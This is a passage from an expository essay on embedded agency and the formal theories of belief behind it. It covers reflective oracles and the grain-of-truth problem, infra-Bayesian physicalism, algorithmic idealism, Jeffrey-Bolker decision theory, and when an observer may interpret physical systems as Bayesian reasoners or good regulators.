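Games raise the same problem even when no one sets out to be contrary. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players act on their predictions, they can't both predict each other better than chance. Game theorists usually resolve this with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half. The equilibrium describes what the players should expect from each other, but doesn't explain how they could learn to expect it.

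Suppose instead that each player starts with a list of strategies the other might be using and updates by Bayes's rule. The list has a *grain of truth* if the player assigns positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. This is realizability applied to games. It is harder to achieve in games because the other player's strategy is a best response to beliefs about the first player, and if each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation finishes.

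Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem in 1993 and gave a small example in which it is solved. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, using strategies from a fixed list. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. Against any strategy on the list, a best response is also on the list. But the list is very short, and it suits only one known game.

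*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles to construct a much larger list. It contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses of players who reason about the whole list. Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not quite stated or solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they then stated and solved it. In matching pennies, their Bayesian players end up choosing heads about half the time if they care mainly about the current round. In games whose rules they don't know, players who sometimes try out a hypothesis at random also come to play nearly best responses to each other.

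Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that after tiny random changes to their rewards, the players almost never learn to predict each other. A rational player randomizes only when two actions are exactly equally good, and the random changes destroy exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only a countable list of possibilities, which excludes such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to make ties exact. This answers the mathematical objection, but the result still relies heavily on exact ties, which physical players have no obvious way to maintain.

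The solution has other limitations. It assumes players have unlimited computing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs, so it doesn't address logical uncertainty. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually approach the right answer but can't compute how close they are. When a program never finishes, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to that program's possible outputs. Every player also has to use the same oracle, although many exist. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, and suggest only tentatively that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle.

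*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes another kind of oracle, which answers questions about the forecasts of a single universal predictor. This oracle avoids the arbitrary assignment, but all agents must start with the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Embedded agents that learn part of the truth

The hypotheses in that framework are whole universes that include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The oracle lets the hypotheses include the true universe even if that universe contains other agents of the same kind, and the usual convergence result can then apply. The framework still assumes a true universe distinct from the agent's model of it.

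Such an agent can make good forecasts and still hold false beliefs about actions it never tries. The paper proves that, in any environment, any fixed behaviour can look best to an agent with suitable starting beliefs, and that nothing the agent sees will ever contradict them. For example, a robot might believe that pushing a certain door leads to disaster and so never push it. An embedded agent may also wrongly believe that an urge to push the door would show that it lives in a terrible universe. Random exploration could correct either belief, but it could also destroy the robot.

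An agent that predicts its own actions may also fail to learn very simple rules. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn that every second digit in a series of ones and zeros repeats the one before it, when the other digits follow no pattern. The predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing digits. An opponent who knows its forecasts can exploit this shortfall when choosing the unpatterned digits.

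Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to a version of AIXI that uses the same predictor for its own actions and its observations. If the unpatterned digits are actions and the others are observations, the environment echoes the agent's actions, but the agent may never learn this. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself is an open question. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for environments that involve no chance.

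*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a more general result for a predictor that uses a reflective oracle. Suppose a rule restricts the probability of the next digit to a range, which may be a single value at some steps and the whole range from 0 to 1 at others. If the rule is true and computable, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the permitted ranges, even if the process that generates the rest of the series is uncomputable.

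The proof builds a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts and changes them only when they break the rule. Because the oracle lets hypotheses consult the predictor, this hypothesis is on the predictor's list, and the log-loss bound applies to it. If the rule and some fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, then on average at most about 3,500 forecasts will miss the permitted range by more than 0.1, however long the series continues.

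This helps Emmy, because a partial hypothesis about her world can be true without exception even though every complete one she can hold is false. A robot might learn that the light above a door is on whenever the door is open, without modelling the people who use the door. Its belief about the light would be true even though it knew little else about the building. Kusum's predictor is far beyond any real robot, so the theorem doesn't show how much of the truth a small agent can learn.

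### Theories written from outside

A commenter on MIRI's essay argues that making these theories more embedded is a mistake, because ideal theories of belief give almost no guidance to an agent inside the world. Under such a theory, the agent should usually search a whole set of practical strategies and follow the best, or average them according to their success. But searching or averaging over the whole set is not itself a practical strategy. In Solomonoff's theory, for example, the average over the computable strategies is uncomputable.

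Any agent that someone builds follows just one of the practical strategies. If averaging several models and preferring simple ones is a good idea, the agent must do both within that strategy. The ideal theory describes only the extra benefit of doing both in a way no agent can. The commenter also denies that good agents approximate the ideal. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consulted every possible chess player and weighted their advice by past results, but the strong player isn't doing that, even approximately.

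MIRI's essay partly anticipates this. It compares its approach to studying an algorithm too slow to run in order to understand faster ones. But it acknowledges that an idealization can differ too much from what it is meant to explain, and that AIXI provides a definition of rationality only because it is much bigger than its environment.

One commenter replies that engineers often start with an ideal method and add assumptions until it becomes practical. Working out how a camera has moved from two scans of a scene is very hard in general, but it takes little computation if the scans differ mainly by simple shifts, rotations and stretches. When the system fails, the engineers can look for the cause among the assumptions they added.

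Another commenter gives chess as a counterexample. *Minimax* search plays perfectly by following every line of play to the end and assuming that each side always chooses its best move. No computer could finish this search, but a program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well, and its design comes directly from the full search. The commenter adds that the more general a problem is, the more its solution tends to look like brute-force search.

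The objector answers with an analogy about π. Ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, while ten terms of 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + … give 3.1418. Both series converge to π, so their shared limit can't explain why the second is so much more accurate after ten terms. Similarly, saying that a chess program is a shortened version of perfect play doesn't explain why it plays well. The objector accepts that practical solutions may often look like search, but finds it odd to tell an agent to search a set that includes every search it could carry out.

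The objection is strongest against using Solomonoff induction or AIXI as advice. It is weaker against the log-loss bound, which also holds for a small robot that averages two hypotheses. The objector could accept the bound for this robot, since the robot actually does the averaging.

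## Formal theories of how an agent's observations relate to the world containing it

The laws of physics describe fields and particles. They don't refer to the door robot's sensor, which reads "open" or "closed", so the laws alone don't predict what the robot will observe. The ideal learners of the earlier sections avoid this problem because their hypotheses predict the learner's observations directly. But the true hypothesis then has to include both the laws of the world and the learner's position in it.

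*Naturalized induction* is MIRI researchers' name for the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Four formal theories relevant to this problem have different starting points.

| Theory | What it takes as given | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | A physical world, and a rule that reads an agent's observations off it | What the agent will observe |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Possible physical states, and possible results of programs | Which programs the physics runs, including the agent's own |
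| Algorithmic idealism | An observer's present state, and a law about which state comes next | An apparent external world, usually shared with other observers |
| Subjective naturalism | The propositions an agent can consider, and its preferences among them | The agent's degrees of belief and values |

### Bridge rules and what they cost

In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, told Filan that physicists prefer theories with simple equations, but those equations don't specify what anyone will see when they turn their head. To predict that, an agent needs a *bridge rule*, which translates physical quantities into the agent's observations, and the agent's actions into physical changes.

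A bridge rule for the door robot would have to locate the robot in the universe, then locate one wire inside it, and then specify which voltages count as "open". In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel think such a rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

By the log-loss bound, a rule of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 bits to an ideal learner's total log loss, far less than the data a camera delivers in a second. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can lose much more. For example, an agent that has to guess a password of 20 random bits may need about a million attempts.

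They also argue that bridge rules make some absurd hypotheses too likely. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, so that every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, after which the strength of electromagnetism changes. The robot's hypothesis already includes a bridge rule for computing the pixels, so this exception might add only 20 bits. It would start with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and if the pixels have never all been black before, no past observation counts against it. Stating the same exception in purely physical terms would also require picking out the camera, which takes roughly as many bits as the bridge rule.

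An agent that defines everything by its own observations also can't ask why it exists, so it can't favour a theory for explaining the agent's origin. Kosoy and Appel also worry that someone could deliberately deceive the agent by simulating its surroundings in a world where the bridge rule is very short. An agent that favours short hypotheses might then become confident that it is in the simulation.

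A bridge hypothesis includes both of the realist's claims. Its physical part describes a world that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, and its bridge rule connects the agent's observations to that world. But the agent can only test the two parts together. A hypothesis on which the door is shut and the sensor reads correctly makes the same predictions as one on which the door is open and the sensor reverses every reading. The agent can choose between them only by preferring the simpler rule, much as Lewis preferred natural referents.

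### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel remove the bridge rule from the hypothesis. In their theory, a hypothesis describes the whole universe without marking out any agent, and the agent looks for itself in that universe by working out where its source code is running. This requires a definition of what it means for a physical universe to run a program.

Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. The physical part is a set of possible histories of the universe, which different hypotheses can describe in different terms, such as quantum fields or tennis balls. The computational part is a set of lists, each giving a result for every program the agent might care about. One list might give 63 for 7 × 9 and another might give 42. An agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know which list is right. The two parts are connected, since the number on a calculator's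 screen depends on the result of the calculation.

An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. This suits an agent that is too small to hold a true description of its world. In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits in a series follow a pattern the agent could learn, but the odd-numbered bits don't fit any of its hypotheses. A Bayesian agent's mistakes about the odd bits can prevent it from learning the pattern in the even ones. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn that pattern without predicting the odd bits.

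The set is also needed to define what it means to run a program. According to Kosoy and Appel, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's result. If an agent is certain of the result, there is no other case to compare it with, and every program counts as running. The agent therefore has to treat more than one result as possible.

Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 0. Under some hypothesis, a light in the corridor has a 90% chance of being on if the output is 1 and a 20% chance if it is 0. The *total variation distance* between the two cases is the largest difference in any event's probability, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that turns a hypothesis into a belief about which programs are running. In this example, it implies that the universe runs the program with a probability of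 at least 70%. That minimum would be 0% if the light behaved the same way in both cases, and 100% if the light were on exactly when the output was 1.

The robot can now use its own source code, which takes a history of readings and outputs an action. A hypothesis predicts an "open" reading if, under that hypothesis, the world would look different depending on what the code outputs after that reading. For example, the robot might drive through the door given one output and wait given another. In that case, the universe is running the code on an "open" reading, which means that the robot gets that reading. The same definition applies to every program, so this robot doesn't need a special rule. The towel hypothesis also becomes very unlikely, because the physical description doesn't give the camera any special status.

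One consequence of this theory is that the number of copies of an agent doesn't matter, only whether the universe runs the agent's code on a given input. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine two servers running the same program in different rooms, then two side by side, and then one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is unclear at what point two copies become one.

Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory assigns the same loss to each policy as the ordinary theory does in a standard case in which a sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment and nothing in the environment simulates the agent.

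### Why such an agent must prefer existing

The bridge transform gives only a minimum, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Any description of the universe might leave out finer details that run more programs. Kosoy's example is that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering people.

This restricts what the agent can want. If the agent would prefer some program not to run, its worst case is always that the program runs, whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse for the agent, which they call the *monotonicity principle*.

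Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences, and the only two possible ones are being in a red room and being in a green room. It may prefer red to green, but it can't rank any outcome below having neither experience or above having both. So it can't consider being in the green room worse than not existing, and no selfish agent of this kind can consider anything worse than death. People don't seem to have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds so bad that it would be better if those worlds didn't exist.

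Kosoy and Appel consider several responses. Perhaps ideal physicalist agents do obey the principle, but people aren't ideal physicalists, or perhaps the mathematics is wrong. Or, since nobody has experienced their own death before, a reasonable agent may always give some probability to surviving it, and so rank death above the worst outcome. Finally, one could accept the principle even though it is strange.

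*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a different bridge transform that removes the restriction. Roughly, it keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can be confident that a program isn't running. The drawback is that extra information can add possibilities, which can't happen with the original transform. Suppose there is one program with two possible results, and only one possible physical state. If the hypothesis leaves the result completely open, the new transform implies that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent then learns that the result is 1, the transform implies that the universe is running it. Neither version yet has a developed theory of how well such an agent would learn.

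The theory fits the independence claim well, because every hypothesis describes a universe in which the agent is just one program among others. It fits realism about objects such as doors less well. The agent's goals depend only on which programs run and on their results, so Kosoy accepts that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. The agent can't prefer a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one to a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. If it wants doors to be open, it can want only that the universe runs certain computations involving open doors. Chalmers argued that people in a simulation are right to believe in tables, but he didn't deny that they could care whether they were in a simulation.

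The theory also partly explains how the robot's beliefs can be about the world. An observation belongs to the robot because the universe runs the robot's own code on it, so no engineer has to label it. But each hypothesis is a mathematical object that connects programs to physical states, and the theory doesn't explain what makes such an object in the robot's memory a description of the actual universe.

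### A door made of readings

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) starts from an observer's state rather than from a world containing the observer. The state includes everything in the observer's memory and present observations, whether conscious or not, and he writes it as a finite string of ones and zeros. His single postulate is that algorithmic probability, the kind Solomonoff used for prediction, gives the chance of each possible next state. States that continue the string in a more compressible way are more likely.

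Müller's postulate doesn't mention an external world and works like a law of nature that acts directly on observers. Its probabilities are objective chances, whereas Solomonoff's were a learner's degrees of belief. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table probably has a high chance of falling next, although it may be too simple to have beliefs. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) adds that an observer that knew its own state should use this chance as its degree of belief.

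The door robot shows how a world might emerge from such a law. Suppose there is no door, and the robot's readings occur with the probabilities that its mixture gives them. Each "open" reading then makes another more likely. The chance of an "open" reading will settle at 80% in half of all cases and at 20% in the rest. Any series of readings has the same probability as if someone had tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to leave a real door open or shut, so the robot could never tell whether there was a door.

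Müller's theorem generalizes this to every computable world. Suppose a K-bit program can calculate a world's predictions for the observer. By the same reasoning as in the log-loss bound, algorithmic probability gives any event at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that this world gives it. Solomonoff's method of prediction succeeds in any computable world, so this world gives a probability of 1 to the event that the observer's chances converge to the ones the world predicts. Under Müller's law, that event therefore has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ.

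Simpler worlds have a higher minimum chance, 1 in 1,024 for a world of 10 bits and about 1 in a million for one of 20 bits. Müller concludes that observers will probably find themselves in what looks like a simple world with probabilistic laws. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because it sets a separate minimum for each world and doesn't show that the chances of all the simple worlds add up to nearly 1.

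A second theorem concerns other observers. Suppose the laws of your apparent world make it almost certain that a friend in it will see the sun rise tomorrow. On the ordinary view, the friend's own chance of seeing the sunrise is the same. In Müller's theory, the friend's chance depends only on the friend's state, so the agreement needs a proof. McQueen and Müller explain that the two chances are close if the friend's state is much more complex than the program that predicts it from your world. Müller thinks ordinary people meet this condition. He calls observers who don't "probabilistic zombies", because what you see happen to them may differ from what probably happens from their own point of view.

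Müller's theory is partly meant for cases in which physics doesn't settle what an observer should expect. In some theories of cosmology, random fluctuations produce brains with false memories, called *Boltzmann brains*, far more often than ordinary brains form. Most would disintegrate almost at once. If you reason by counting observers, you should conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Müller replies that the number of copies doesn't matter, because a sudden burst of chaotic radiation isn't a compressible continuation of an ordinary life. McQueen objects that a state can contain unconscious information about its surroundings, as the insect's does, and that this might make the disintegration predictable. Müller answers that almost all randomly formed brains are unrelated to their surroundings.

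### Whether a derived world is independent

Observers in Müller's theory can't choose what happens to them, and the probabilities of what happens to them don't depend on what they believe. They can be badly surprised, because much of their own state is hidden from them. So in this theory, the law that gives these probabilities and the mathematics behind it are independent of every agent's beliefs.

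It is less clear that the table is independent. McQueen and Müller describe the emergent external world as itself a property of the insect's state, which is more than a set of beliefs but includes everything the insect remembers. In the robot's case, the chance of "open" before the first reading is 50%, and on their account there is no further fact about whether the door is open or shut. A realist thinks there is already such a fact and that it explains the readings, whereas the emergent door is only a summary of them.

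Müller could reply that the emergent world is a definite mathematical process, which can include doors that nobody has looked behind. But many such processes fit the same state, and before the observer's later states occur, nothing in the theory determines which one is real. The theory therefore supports only a weak version of the independence claim, like the one Devitt called a fig leaf. It gives more support to a looser version of the aboutness claim, since beliefs can be about the emergent world and wrong about it.

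McQueen, a realist, asks what Müller's chances are chances of. If a surgeon divides a patient's brain and puts the halves into two bodies, a self that jumps from one state to the next must end up in one body and leave the other without a self. If a self is instead a series of connected states, something has to connect them. Realists can appeal to continuity in space and time, but Müller's states aren't in space or time. Müller replies that his theory doesn't need selves, and that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. Both accept that he needs to explain the chances more clearly.

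*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) also objects that Müller's theory seems to describe an observer from the outside while omitting the outsider who would give that description. The engineer's diagram would look much like Müller's theory if everything were erased except the counter and the rule for updating it. The mathematics is also unfinished. The version with the theorems assumes that observers never forget anything. The revised text of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) withdraws several claims from its first version and describes the approach as a research programme.

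### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

A theory can describe only how an agent thinks about a world that includes it, without deriving the agent from the world or the world from the agent. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, calls this first-person naturalism, and others call a similar view *subjective naturalism*. It requires a model of an agent's thinking to cover everything the agent reasons about, including itself (*richness*), and to leave out anything the agent is certain can't happen (*austerity*).

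Leonard Savage's decision theory, the standard one in much of economics, meets neither requirement. It starts with a set of *states*, which describe everything outside the agent's control, and a set of *consequences*. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The theory violates richness because the agent has degrees of belief about the states but not about its own acts, so it can't assign a probability to pushing the door.

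Savage's theory also requires the agent to have preferences among all possible acts. With two states and three consequences, there are nine acts. One of them might cause a nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't. The agent has to rank this act even if it is certain that nothing it could do would have those effects, which violates austerity.

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. Their theory has a single collection of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not". It includes "The door will open", "I will push the door" and "I will be 80% confident that the door is open", each with a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

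| Proposition | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I push and the door opens | 40% | 10 |
| I push and the door stays shut | 10% | −5 |
| I wait and the door opens | 10% | 10 |
| I wait and the door stays shut | 40% | 0 |

The desirability of pushing is (0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.5 = 7, and that of waiting is (0.1 × 10) / 0.5 = 2. The table also implies that the robot thinks it is 50% likely to push, whereas Savage's theory doesn't assign probabilities to an agent's own acts.

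In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, every proposition divides into more specific ones. "The door is open" divides into "the door is open and the light is on" and "the door is open and the light is off", and each of these divides further, without end. No proposition settles every question, and the theory doesn't assume a set of complete possible worlds. The theory suits an agent like Emmy, who can't hold a complete description of her world.

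But the theory doesn't make Emmy's task manageable. If every proposition can be divided, there are infinitely many, and no physical robot can store a probability for each. Herrmann sets such limits aside and studies an ideal reasoner who regards herself as part of nature.

Herrmann also argues that Jeffrey's theory doesn't quite meet the richness requirement. It gives a probability to "I will push" and to "it will rain", but doesn't represent the agent's view that only the first is up to it. He suggests that an agent regards something as under its control if the probability it gives that thing follows how much it desires it. If the robot comes to find pushing more desirable, it becomes more confident that it will push, whereas wanting rain doesn't make it expect rain.

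This kind of naturalism gives little support to either of the realist's claims. What counts as natural depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that believes in angels can include them. An agent that is certain there are no locks leaves them out, and the theory does not make this a mistake even if every door in the building has one. A realist can add a world that makes the propositions true or false, but the theory doesn't need one. The theory also assumes that the propositions are about doors and rain, which is what the aboutness claim is meant to establish.

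### Beliefs that leave out where the believer is

Propositions like "the door is open" don't specify which door, which raises the question of whether a belief's content can depend on the believer's position in the world. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, many philosophers think that ordinary beliefs have objective content, which is true or false of the world as a whole and doesn't vary with a person's position in it. Some think that all beliefs are like this. Others accept that beliefs such as "it is now noon" are different, but treat them as exceptions that need special rules.

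Schwarz argues that the information we get from our senses is never objective in this way. When he looks at a red wall, he learns that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not that Wolfgang Schwarz is a metre from a red wall at a particular time on 22 January 2026. If he had forgotten who he was or what day it was, looking at the wall wouldn't help, because the light-sensitive cells in his eyes respond the same way wherever and whenever light hits them.

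The same is true of the door robot. Suppose two identical robots are in otherwise identical corridors, one with an open door and the other with a shut one, and both counters are at 2. The robots are in the same internal state, but one is right and the other is wrong. If their shared belief were a single claim about the whole world, it couldn't be true for one robot and false for the other. The belief is closer to "the door in front of me is open now", which is true or false only once we specify a robot and a time.

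The aboutness claim therefore needs a small correction to say that the world makes a robot's belief true or false given where and when the robot has it. This correction is consistent with the independence claim, because which corridor a robot is in doesn't depend on what it believes. It also doesn't require Nagel's view from nowhere.

It does cast doubt on the idea behind bridge hypotheses that an agent first describes the whole universe and then works out its own place in it. The robot can be right about the door in front of it without knowing which corridor it is in, although an engineer would need to know the corridor to check whether the counter is right.

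## When an observer can read beliefs into a physical system

A turnstile might add one to a number when someone enters a building and subtract one when someone leaves. The door robot's counter changes in the same way after "open" and "closed" readings, but only the robot's counter is labelled "belief". *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) examines when an observer can reasonably treat a physical system's states as beliefs. In its theory, the observer chooses the interpretation, but the way the system changes limits the choice.

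### The consistency condition

Virgo and colleagues call the system a *machine*. It has internal states, possible inputs, and a rule, possibly random, for how each input changes the state. To interpret the machine, an observer chooses a model and an *interpretation map*. The model lists the possible hidden states of some outside world and gives the probability of each input in each hidden state. The interpretation map, ψ, assigns each internal state of the machine a probability distribution over those hidden states. The observer treats this distribution as what the machine believes when it is in that state.

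In the simplest case, the hidden state never changes. Suppose input *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y′*. The interpretation is consistent if, for every hidden state *h*,

ψ(*h* | *y*) × φ(*s* | *h*) = P(*s* | *y*) × ψ(*h* | *y′*).

Here ψ(*h* | *y*) is the probability of hidden state *h* under the machine's belief in state *y*, φ(*s* | *h*) is the probability of input *s* under the model, given *h*, and P(*s* | *y*) is the probability of *s* averaged over the belief. Dividing both sides by P(*s* | *y*) gives Bayes's rule. So the machine's new state must stand for the belief that a Bayesian with the old belief would reach after seeing the input.

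The door robot passes this test. At *n* = 1, it is 80% confident that the door is open, and an "open" reading raises the counter to 2. The left side for an open door is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the overall probability of an "open" reading is 0.68. The test therefore requires a belief of 0.64 / 0.68, or 94.1%, at *n* = 2, which matches the robot's belief.

Some interpretations fail. Suppose an observer claims that the robot believes its sensor is right 90% of the time when the door is open but only 60% of the time when it is shut. An "open" reading would then multiply the odds that the door is open by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and a "closed" reading would divide them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. After one of each, the odds would be lower than before, but the counter would be back at its old value, so the same state would have to stand for two different beliefs. Anyone can therefore test whether an interpretation is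 consistent by measuring how the machine's states change.

The condition depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. If every input could take the machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations would give it the same belief in every state. Applied strictly, this is a problem for real hardware, because a rare fault might flip any combination of bits. A counter that stops at 127 also fails the condition, because an "open" reading at 127 should raise the belief but leaves the counter unchanged. A physical robot therefore satisfies the condition only approximately, while Virgo and colleagues cover only exact Bayesian updating and leave approximate updating to future work.

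### One counter, many beliefs

If the observer's model gives the sensor an accuracy of *a* and the robot starts at even odds, its belief that the door is open is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *a*)/*a*)ⁿ).

Every value of *a* strictly between 0 and 1 gives a consistent interpretation of the same counter.

| Sensor accuracy in the model | Belief at *n* = 1 | Belief at *n* = 2 | Belief at *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
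| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The machine adds one and subtracts one in every row, so its workings don't determine whether the robot's degree of belief is 94.1% or 69.2%. In the 50% row, the robot regards its sensor as useless and never changes its mind. In the 20% row, it regards its sensor as usually wrong, so a high count means it believes the door is shut.

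The observer can also choose the starting belief. If the robot starts with odds of 1 to 16 that the door is open, and its sensor is 80% accurate, its odds are even when the counter reaches 2. With other starting odds, *n* = 2 can consistently represent any degree of belief strictly between 0% and 100%. The hidden states could also be those of a lamp in another city instead of the door, because the mathematics contains only two labels, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Putnam's shuffle worked similarly on words.

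Interpretations of the same machine can differ even in what they take it to be uncertain about. Suppose the robot stores the number of "open" and "closed" readings separately. Virgo and colleagues show that any interpretation of the simple counter carries over to this machine, because the two numbers determine their difference. But an observer can also interpret the machine as estimating the bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After five "open" readings and three "closed" ones, the robot under the first interpretation is 94.1% sure that the door is open and gives the next reading a 76.5% chance of being "open". Under the second, it has no beliefs about the door, and if it began by treating every bias as equally likely, it gives the next reading a 60% chance of being "open".

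### Consistent beliefs that are wrong

The consistency condition doesn't mention what actually produces the inputs. Virgo and colleagues designed it this way so that a machine could reason correctly in one environment, move to another, and make the same inferences there even though those inferences are now wrong.

For example, suppose a faulty circuit passes on each sensor reading four times. A single "open" measurement then takes the counter from 0 to 4, and on the usual interpretation the robot becomes 99.6% confident that the door is open, although the measurement justifies only 80%. The robot has followed Bayes's rule, but under a model that wrongly treats the four copies as independent readings.

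Consistency therefore allows misrepresentation but does not establish that a belief is about anything real. An observer can interpret the counter as a belief about the door even if the robot's sensor is loose, because the observer chose the hidden states.

The condition also does not restrict how a machine responds to inputs that its model rules out. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with three states, which an observer can interpret as undecided, certain that the hidden state is *h*₁, and certain that it is *h*₂. If the machine is certain of *h*₁ and receives an input that its model rules out, Bayes's rule requires dividing by zero, so it does not specify an updated belief. The machine may then do anything, even change state at random, without making the interpretation inconsistent.

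### Adding goals

An agent's actions might help an observer choose between interpretations. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the theory to machines whose outputs count as actions. The observer's model then also includes the effects of actions and a reward for each action in each hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs follow Bayes's rule and, in every internal state, the machine takes an action that maximizes expected total reward given its belief, with later rewards counting for less.

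Biehl and Virgo construct a machine that meets this condition from a known solution to a small decision problem. The machine never observes its rewards, and both the rewards and the hidden states need to exist only in the observer's mathematics.

The observer can also vary the goals it attributes to the robot. Suppose a bell rings after an unpredictable number of readings, and the robot must then drive forward or turn back. It drives forward only if *n* is at least 2. Getting through an open door scores 1 point, hitting a shut one loses *c* points, and turning back scores 0. Driving forward is then the better choice when the odds that the door is open are greater than *c*.

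With an 80% accurate sensor, the odds are 4 to 1 at *n* = 1 and 16 to 1 at *n* = 2, so the robot's behaviour is optimal if *c* is between 4 and 16. With a 60% accurate sensor, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.25 to 1, so the same behaviour is optimal if *c* is between 1.5 and 2.25. An observer can say either that the robot trusts its sensor and cares a lot about crashes, or that it distrusts its sensor and cares much less about them.

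In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what an observer could conclude about a system if they knew only how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that sometimes produces a success signal and attributes this environment to the system. The system needn't be able to see the signal. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximizes the probability of at least one success in that environment.

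McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has a permissible attribution. If a system is deterministic, an observer can even make its behaviour the only optimal one by imagining an environment in which any departure from it would permanently destroy the system's chance of success. For example, an observer could attribute to a parked car the belief that moving would permanently prevent it from achieving its goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would often help to explain a real agent, but their theory can't yet rank one attribution above another. Under the current theory, therefore, showing that a system behaves optimally for some goal and some beliefs does not show that it is an agent.

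Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behavior in less artificial cases. Suppose a robot has to make one delivery and can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case the next customer is on the left, and a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case the customer is on the right. A second delivery is worth nothing, so the robot should go right. An observer could describe it as certain that it hasn't delivered yet, or as 90% sure that it has and indifferent to delivering again. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can maintain either kind of description as the robot acts and observes. The first requires the observer to update the robot's beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, even when it has.

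This result can fail for agents with limited memory, whose best policy sometimes involves choosing at random. The theory also can't distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A real agent might believe the first without working out the second.

### Does every good regulator have a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does with temperature. They counted a regulator as a model of a system if the system's states map onto the regulator's states, making the regulator's states a simplified copy of the system's.

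Their theorem doesn't prove the claim in their title, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Suppose two settings of a heater warm a cold room equally well, and the thermostat picks one at random. It regulates as well as a simpler thermostat, but the temperature no longer determines its response. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth with pointing out this gap. They add that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

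Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, using a different idea of a model. Their agent and its environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. A belief is the set of environment states that the agent hasn't ruled out, without probabilities assigned to them. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

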